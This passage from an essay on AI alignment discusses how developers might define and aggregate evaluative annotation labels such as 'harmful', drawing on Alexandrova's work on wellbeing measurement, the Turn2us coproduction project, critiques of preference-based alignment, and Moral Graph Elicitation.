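No clean test separates factual questions from evaluative ones. The best reason to sort them anyway is that any single method of combining labels would suit only some of the questions. Taking a majority vote on every question would count minority values as errors, while publishing how annotators split on every question would present a wrong drug dose as a matter of opinion.

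The threshold model also suggests that a rough sorting of questions into factual and evaluative is enough. Suppose two communities have average thresholds of 4.0 and 4.1. Large panels from the two will disagree only about items with a severity between those figures, so a team can pool their answers as if the question were factual, even if the label is as thick as "cruel". If the averages are 4 and 6, the team can't pool the answers this way. Whether pooling is acceptable depends on how many labels would change if the team recruited different people, which it can measure by having two quite different groups label the same few hundred items. If many labels differ, the team can give both groups the relevant facts and see whether the difference remains. It can do this without settling whether cruelty has a descriptive shape.

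This test cannot detect a bad standard that both groups share. Most people in two countries may once have agreed that beating a child was not cruel. Their agreement would have made the label stable but not correct, so the test shows only when a pooled label does not depend on who happened to be recruited.

There is some evidence that asking separate questions works in practice. In *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys et al., 2026), veterinary professionals, students and recent graduates assessed 4,986 claims from AI-written answers to veterinary questions. They judged whether the cited sources supported each claim and, separately, how much harm could result if the claim was wrong and a vet acted on it. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.623 on support and 0.462 on harm. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the support question had two possible answers and the harm question had five.

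Kartáč and colleagues averaged the answers about sources, but for harm they used a statistical model that adjusts for how each annotator used the scale. They raised each claim's harm score to the power of 2.426 to get its weight. They chose this exponent so that, if all five levels of harm were equally common, claims at the highest level would carry half the total weight. Choosing one half is a value judgment, like choosing the weights in any rubric.

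When a language model answered the two questions separately, its combined scores also matched the experts' much better than when it gave one overall score. For one model, the correlation was 0.76 with separate questions and 0.46 with a single overall score. Some of that gap arises because the researchers used the same formula to combine the experts' answers and the model's. But putting both questions in one prompt made the same model slightly worse at the factual one, with a correlation of 0.768 instead of 0.790. The harm question may have affected how the model read the sources, though the longer prompt alone could also have caused the drop.

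The main danger of sorting labels into factual and evaluative is that people will trust the factual ones too much. Labels that fit neither category, such as "misleading", are the most likely to cause problems. For these labels, treating a question of value as factual is the worse mistake, because a team that keeps only the majority's label permanently loses the dissenting answers. A team that treats a factual question as evaluative and keeps every answer can still take a majority vote later.

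## Projects in which affected people help define the term

If a pooled label depends on whom a team recruits, the team could ask the people the label affects to help define it. Social scientists have tried this with words such as "wellbeing" and "thriving", and several researchers now want AI developers to do something similar.

### Mixed claims

To test the claim "Long commutes are associated with lower wellbeing", researchers can time commutes with a clock, but they must decide what it means for a life to go well before they can measure wellbeing. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation a mixed claim if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. Prudential values concern what is good for the person herself.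 "The new chatbot gives half as many harmful answers as the old one" is also a mixed claim.

Values enter science in other ways, for example when researchers choose a topic or decide how much evidence to require before acting on a hypothesis. Even without these influences, the claim about commuting would still presuppose a view of wellbeing.

Psychologists mostly use three such views: having more pleasant than unpleasant emotions, being satisfied with life overall, and flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice limits what they can find. Researchers who ask only about life satisfaction can't discover that a man who complains constantly is doing well, nor can those who measure only moods discover this about a tortured artist.

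Ernest Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising judgments suggests that researchers could avoid endorsing a definition of wellbeing by writing "If wellbeing is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with less of it". Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which definition to study. Researchers could adopt the public's view, but the public disagrees, and any way of settling the disagreement is evaluative. They can't test every view, because there are too many, including the view that wellbeing is knowledge of God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but value judgments come up throughout a study, and scientists learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to believe that attachment is crucial to a child's wellbeing because they knew how institutions affect orphans.

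This is a good argument for giving scientists a say in the definition, but a weaker one against Nagel's conditional sentences, which stay accurate whoever chose the condition. The practical problem is that readers forget the condition, just as later users of a dataset forget that "harmful" was defined as a fast of more than three days.

Alexandrova worries about two dangers in particular. She calls one imposition, when researchers judge people's lives by a standard those people have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. She reports that an economist at the UK Treasury told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes three rules:

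1. Researchers should state the value judgments behind their measures and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. They should check whether a finding holds on the rival definitions. If it does, nobody has to choose between them.
3. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to a public deliberation that includes scholars, the people who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a representative sample of those it will affect.

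Developers could apply the second rule with little extra work. A company that wants to claim its new chatbot is less harmful could score the chatbot's answers with both the hospital's weights and the search company's. If the new chatbot does better on both, the dispute about weights doesn't affect that claim.

Alexandrova describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public between 2010 and 2012 whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of wellbeing. The final list included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. The office settled the experts' disagreement largely by including as many measures as it could. This works when the statistics are reported separately, but an annotator who must choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" needs the measures combined, which reopens the disagreement about how to weight them.

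### Three options for a thick term

In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) ask what researchers should do when the name for what they study is a thick term. They describe three options, which they think are probably the only ones.

| Option | What researchers do | For "harmful" in the fasting example | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | Drop the evaluation and define the word for the purposes of the study | Any plan for a fast of more than three days counts | The work is theoretical and far from any application |
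| In-house judgment | Defend a definition by their own values or their discipline's | The developer's staff decide how much risk is too much and publish their reasons | The finding holds on any definition |
| Legitimate process | Share the decision with the people it affects | People who fast, people with diabetes, doctors and the developer agree on a standard | The work will influence policy or people's lives |

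The developers' own definitions of "helpful" and "harmful" mostly belong in the first two rows.

Alexandrova and Fabian object to redefining words as technical terms because scientists owe the public an account of things the public cares about, and a redefined word may no longer refer to any of them. They object to judgments made only by researchers because knowledge about wellbeing is spread among many people. A psychologist who cites Aristotle for her definition has not shown that the people she studies accept it.

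They also think that some researchers claim democratic support they haven't earned. Defenders of life-satisfaction surveys call them democratic because each person judges her life by whatever matters to her. But nobody asked the respondents whether satisfaction is a fair measure of their wellbeing, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 captures it. Annotation that surveys opinions is democratic in the same limited sense, since annotators can judge for themselves whether a post is hateful but can't decide whether that is the right question. Jury learning likewise lets a developer choose whose judgments to imitate without giving those people any control over the label.

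A fair process can still adopt a bad definition of wellbeing, as someone who believes there is a correct account of it may object. Alexandrova's argument allows for this. She claims only that people who could criticise a standard should give it some trust once it has survived open criticism. The legitimate process is therefore closer to preference aggregation than to a search for truth, although participants may correct each other's factual mistakes.

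### Defining "thriving" with Turn2us

Alexandrova and Fabian tried the third option themselves. Turn2us, a British charity that offers grants and benefits advice to people in financial difficulty, wanted to know what thriving means for its clients and whether its work helps them to thrive. The project used coproduction, which they define as sharing power and responsibility in defining a thick concept and measuring it. It assumes that people who have been poor, people who run services and academics each know something the others don't. The project had four main steps:

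1. About 1,550 users of the charity's services answered a survey about what thriving meant to them and what other people misunderstood about it.
2. A working group met to write a definition. It had four members with experience of financial hardship, three academics and five people from the charity. Members interviewed one another, and the academics sorted the themes of 23 interviews for the whole group to debate.
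3. The group showed its draft to the charity's directors and then to a workshop with 12 more people who had experienced hardship. Most of their suggestions concerned wording.
4. The charity published a report and asked its newsletter readers whether they agreed with it.

The group compared thriving to a tree. The roots and soil represent the means a person needs, such as money, housing, health and freedom from discrimination. The trunk and branches represent the process of finding out what kind of life suits her. The leaves and flowers represent the results, such as supportive relationships, control over her own life and a sense of purpose.

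The participants with experience of hardship said very little about pleasure or life satisfaction, which psychologists often use to measure wellbeing. One said that she would have called herself satisfied when she lived with an abusive husband, so a satisfaction survey would have recorded her as doing well. She recognised only later how bad that life had been. The group also rejected longer questionnaires, because people desperate for money shouldn't have to answer dozens of questions before they get help.

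These objections are the best evidence that the process affected the content, since without that process the academics could have picked a standard scale. But the project had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree is a better account of thriving than one the academics would have written alone. Alexandrova and Fabian claim only that the case shows coproduction is possible. When they wrote, they had a definition and some candidate questions but no validated scale.

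The evidence that other clients agreed is weak. Seventeen people answered the last survey, about one for every ninety who had answered the first. On average, they rated the report 4.06 out of 5 for how well it reflected their own experience, but people who read a long report and then fill in a form about it are probably more sympathetic than most.

The work was slow and expensive for the size of the group. The charity paid participants with experience of hardship the London Living Wage, then £11 an hour. A chair wrote rules to stop anyone from dominating the discussion. Participants did not want to manage the project or analyse transcripts, so the academics did most of the sorting. The final model came from the analysis of a researcher who already knew the theories of wellbeing. A second analyst, who didn't know them, found similar themes, which makes it less likely that the first had simply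 found what he expected.

Kathryn Oliver, Anita Kothari and Nicholas Mays criticised coproduction more generally in 2019. They argued that its advocates in health research seldom consider its drawbacks, which include conflicts between participants and risks to their careers, and that there is little strong evidence of its benefits. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that consultation can also become box-ticking and that organisations can use it as public relations. They offer no simple remedy beyond doing it carefully.

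Alexandrova and Fabian also concede that a coproduced measure may be technically weaker. Specialists usually test a questionnaire last, and they may delete a question with poor statistical properties even if patients think it describes something crucial to their lives. Alexandrova and Fabian would rather let patients contest these deletions, because the specialists' choices also involve judgment. That seems fair for a question the specialists merely find inconvenient, but it is harder to defend keeping a question that the same patient answers differently every week when nothing in her life has changed.

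### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences, such as annotators' choices between two answers, leave out the thick content of human values. They call their target preferentism, a cluster of four assumptions:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.
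- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

A common version of the first assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, states that the probability of choosing an option c grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here U is the person's utility and β is how reliably she chooses what she values most. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with each answer's score equal to β times its expected utility. We can infer only the product of β and U from her choices. Reversing the sign of both leaves the predictions unchanged, so the formula alone can't distinguish a person who tries to get what she wants from one who reliably picks what she wants least. The second hypothesis is silly, but we need assumptions from outside the data to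 rule it out. Annotators' labels had the same problem, because we could infer only the difference between threshold and bias from them, not either value separately.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people construct preferences from reasons. Suppose two annotators both prefer a refusal to the five-day fasting plan, one because she worries about users with diabetes and the other because he thinks only doctors should give medical advice. If the next plan comes from a hospital and excludes anyone with diabetes, both may accept it. If it excludes them but comes from a fitness blogger, only the annotator worried about diabetes will. These responses can't be predicted from a record of the original choices alone.

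A defender of preferences can answer that developers should collect more comparisons, including some of plans written by hospitals and bloggers, until the pattern shows why people prefer one plan to another. This would work when developers know which comparisons to ask for. But the possible comparisons are endless, and a developer who has never thought of medical authority as a value has no reason to vary the author of the plan.

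Preferences can also come from habit, pressure or addiction. Economists sometimes exclude choices made under these conditions, but then they need a standard for deciding which conditions distort a choice. That standard relies on thick concepts such as "manipulation", which they can't derive from the preferences themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. An annotator would then judge whether a good assistant would give a particular answer, and her judgment may differ from her own preference. They present this as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for any part of it.

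*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that one person holds several values and may not think of all of them during a single comparison, especially if nobody will hold her accountable for it. A hurried annotator might consider the user's freedom and forget about diabetes, then do the opposite an hour later. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes many preference datasets for containing largely nonsensical conversations in which annotators pick the less absurd of two answers. It recommends that researchers attend to the thick/thin distinction and treat values as products of particular societies. *Accounting for Context* (2026) similarly criticizes research on moral uncertainty, which often reduces an ethical theory to a ranking of options and omits the theory's reasons for that ranking. These criticisms of the usual methods do not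 show that an alternative would work better.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method that records reasons. They take from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that values are criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion expresses something she cherishes, so only the second is a value. The method, called Moral Graph Elicitation, works like this:

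1. Participants see a question that somebody might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
2. A chatbot interviews each participant about what the answer should pay attention to.
3. The system writes the result on a "values card", which describes what matters to the participant in this situation. One criterion was whether the answer helps the girl find people with more life experience who can give her perspective.
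4. Participants see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser to follow in that situation.
5. The software joins these judgments into a network, the moral graph, with links from less wise values to wiser ones. Values that many participants judge wiser rise to the top.

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" tested its method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on a representative sample of 500 Americans using three deliberately divisive questions. In the test, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't win. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although no one had named these people as experts in advance.

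This result is encouraging, especially on abortion. But the percentages measure satisfaction with the procedure, and people may have rated it more generously because a patient interviewer had just asked about their values. A comparison group that simply voted on possible answers would have shown how much of the satisfaction came from the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model for future work, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot can learn from the graph or that people would like its answers.

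The method may also reach agreement partly by replacing the question participants disagree about. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of the Bible. After reflection, they wanted it to help her talk to trusted mentors and connect the choice to her faith, which a supporter of abortion rights can accept much more easily. But a participant who thinks abortion is wrong may feel that the interview has replaced her view with a milder one, because the method treats "pro-life" as an ideological commitment and filters it out. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards. This is a good reply if participants understood a card as one of their values, but a weaker one if they took it as a replacement for their view on abortion.

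"Wiser" is an evaluative word, and the method leaves each participant to interpret it. The majority judgments may also form a cycle. For example, two-thirds of participants might think following faith is wiser than following independence, two-thirds that following family is wiser than following faith, and two-thirds that following independence is wiser than following family. This can happen even if every participant is consistent. No value then ranks as the wisest, and the designers have to choose a rule for breaking the cycle, as in voting.

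### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Full-Stack Alignment* that people should align AI systems and institutions with human values together, because even an AI system that does exactly what its company wants can harm society if the company's goals are bad. They think both need "thick models of value", which record values along with the reasons for them and their social meaning. A ranking of answers is thin in this sense, and so is the bare instruction "be harmless", although "harmless" is a thick word.

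They oppose two current methods, recording preferences and writing values down as plain text, as companies do in constitutions and lists of principles. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction "Be helpful" doesn't determine whether the chatbot should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers. This is a fair criticism of a short list of principles, but it applies less well to Anthropic's later constitution for Claude, which gives reasons and discusses how helpfulness relates to people's long-term interests.

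In place of both methods, Edelman and colleagues want rules for what may count as a value, much as grammar determines what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. They suggest four kinds of rule:

- Limit what a value can be about, for example by excluding mere means such as getting rich.
- Require a link to real practice, so that a norm counts only if a community accepts it or uses it to cooperate.
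- Require a basic kind of fitness, such as being useful from many people's points of view or being something people could justify to one another.
- Define when one value improves on another. For example, respect for one's listeners might explain when honesty should outweigh tact.

Edelman and colleagues' main example is the moral graph, but all three of its inventors also worked on this paper, so it is less independent support than it may seem. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, and their proposals go far beyond the evidence. One is for an intermediary that would negotiate on behalf of many consumers and pay an AI company according to how much its users flourish. This would require defining and measuring flourishing, and the Turn2us project ended without a validated scale even though it involved only one charity's clients and had a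 great deal of goodwill.

### Disagreement, selection and scale

Affected people may disagree about a thick word as much as annotators do. People who fast for religious reasons may want the opposite label from people recovering from eating disorders when the question is whether the five-day plan is harmful. Supporters of participation can reply that discussion at least shows why people disagree, and that participants may accept a decision they argued against. The trial of the moral graph supports the second point. If participants still disagree, they could adopt two standards, such as a stricter one for users who mention an eating disorder. But people who have worked together for months may agree out of politeness, so a project should record objections privately before and after its meetings.

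The choice of participants can decide the result, as it does with a panel of annotators. Turn2us recruited from a list of people interested in this kind of work and may remove people who are dismissive or domineering. This makes the group productive, but also more likely to agree than the charity's clients as a whole. Klingefjord and colleagues avoided this by using a national sample, in which the few people most affected by a question can be outvoted. If 2 percent of adults have had an eating disorder that fasting could bring back, a sample of 500 will include only about ten of them. A project could recruit extra people from such groups, but somebody would then have to decide how much more their views should count.

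A definition that suits one group may not suit another. The tree describes thriving for people in financial hardship in Britain, and Alexandrova and Fabian accept that coproduction may be wrong for national statistics. They see the local detail as a strength because Turn2us needed a concept for its own clients. The charity's team hopes to build more general definitions by bringing similar organisations together, though each round will lose detail. Chatbot developers have a harder problem because they serve people in many countries. Users in Lagos, for example, may reasonably object to being bound by a definition of "harmful" chosen by a panel in Manchester.

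Cost is probably the most serious obstacle. At the rate of 500 people for three questions, a developer would need 50,000 participants to cover 300 contested questions, and more to repeat the exercise when opinions change. Software interviews are much cheaper than the meetings at Turn2us, and values that apply to one question may help with others. But Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question whether the moral graph can work for larger and more diverse populations.

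A developer can reduce the cost by asking affected people only to set the standard and paying annotators to apply it. A panel might spend several days deciding how much risk a fasting plan may carry, whose risk counts and which warnings are enough, and annotators could then follow those decisions for thousands of answers. If a case came up that the panel hadn't considered, such as a parent asking about a fast for a child, annotators could send it back to the panel instead of guessing. The panel would have to stay available for as long as the developer uses the label, and the developer would have to publish the panel's decisions so that people outside it could object to them.
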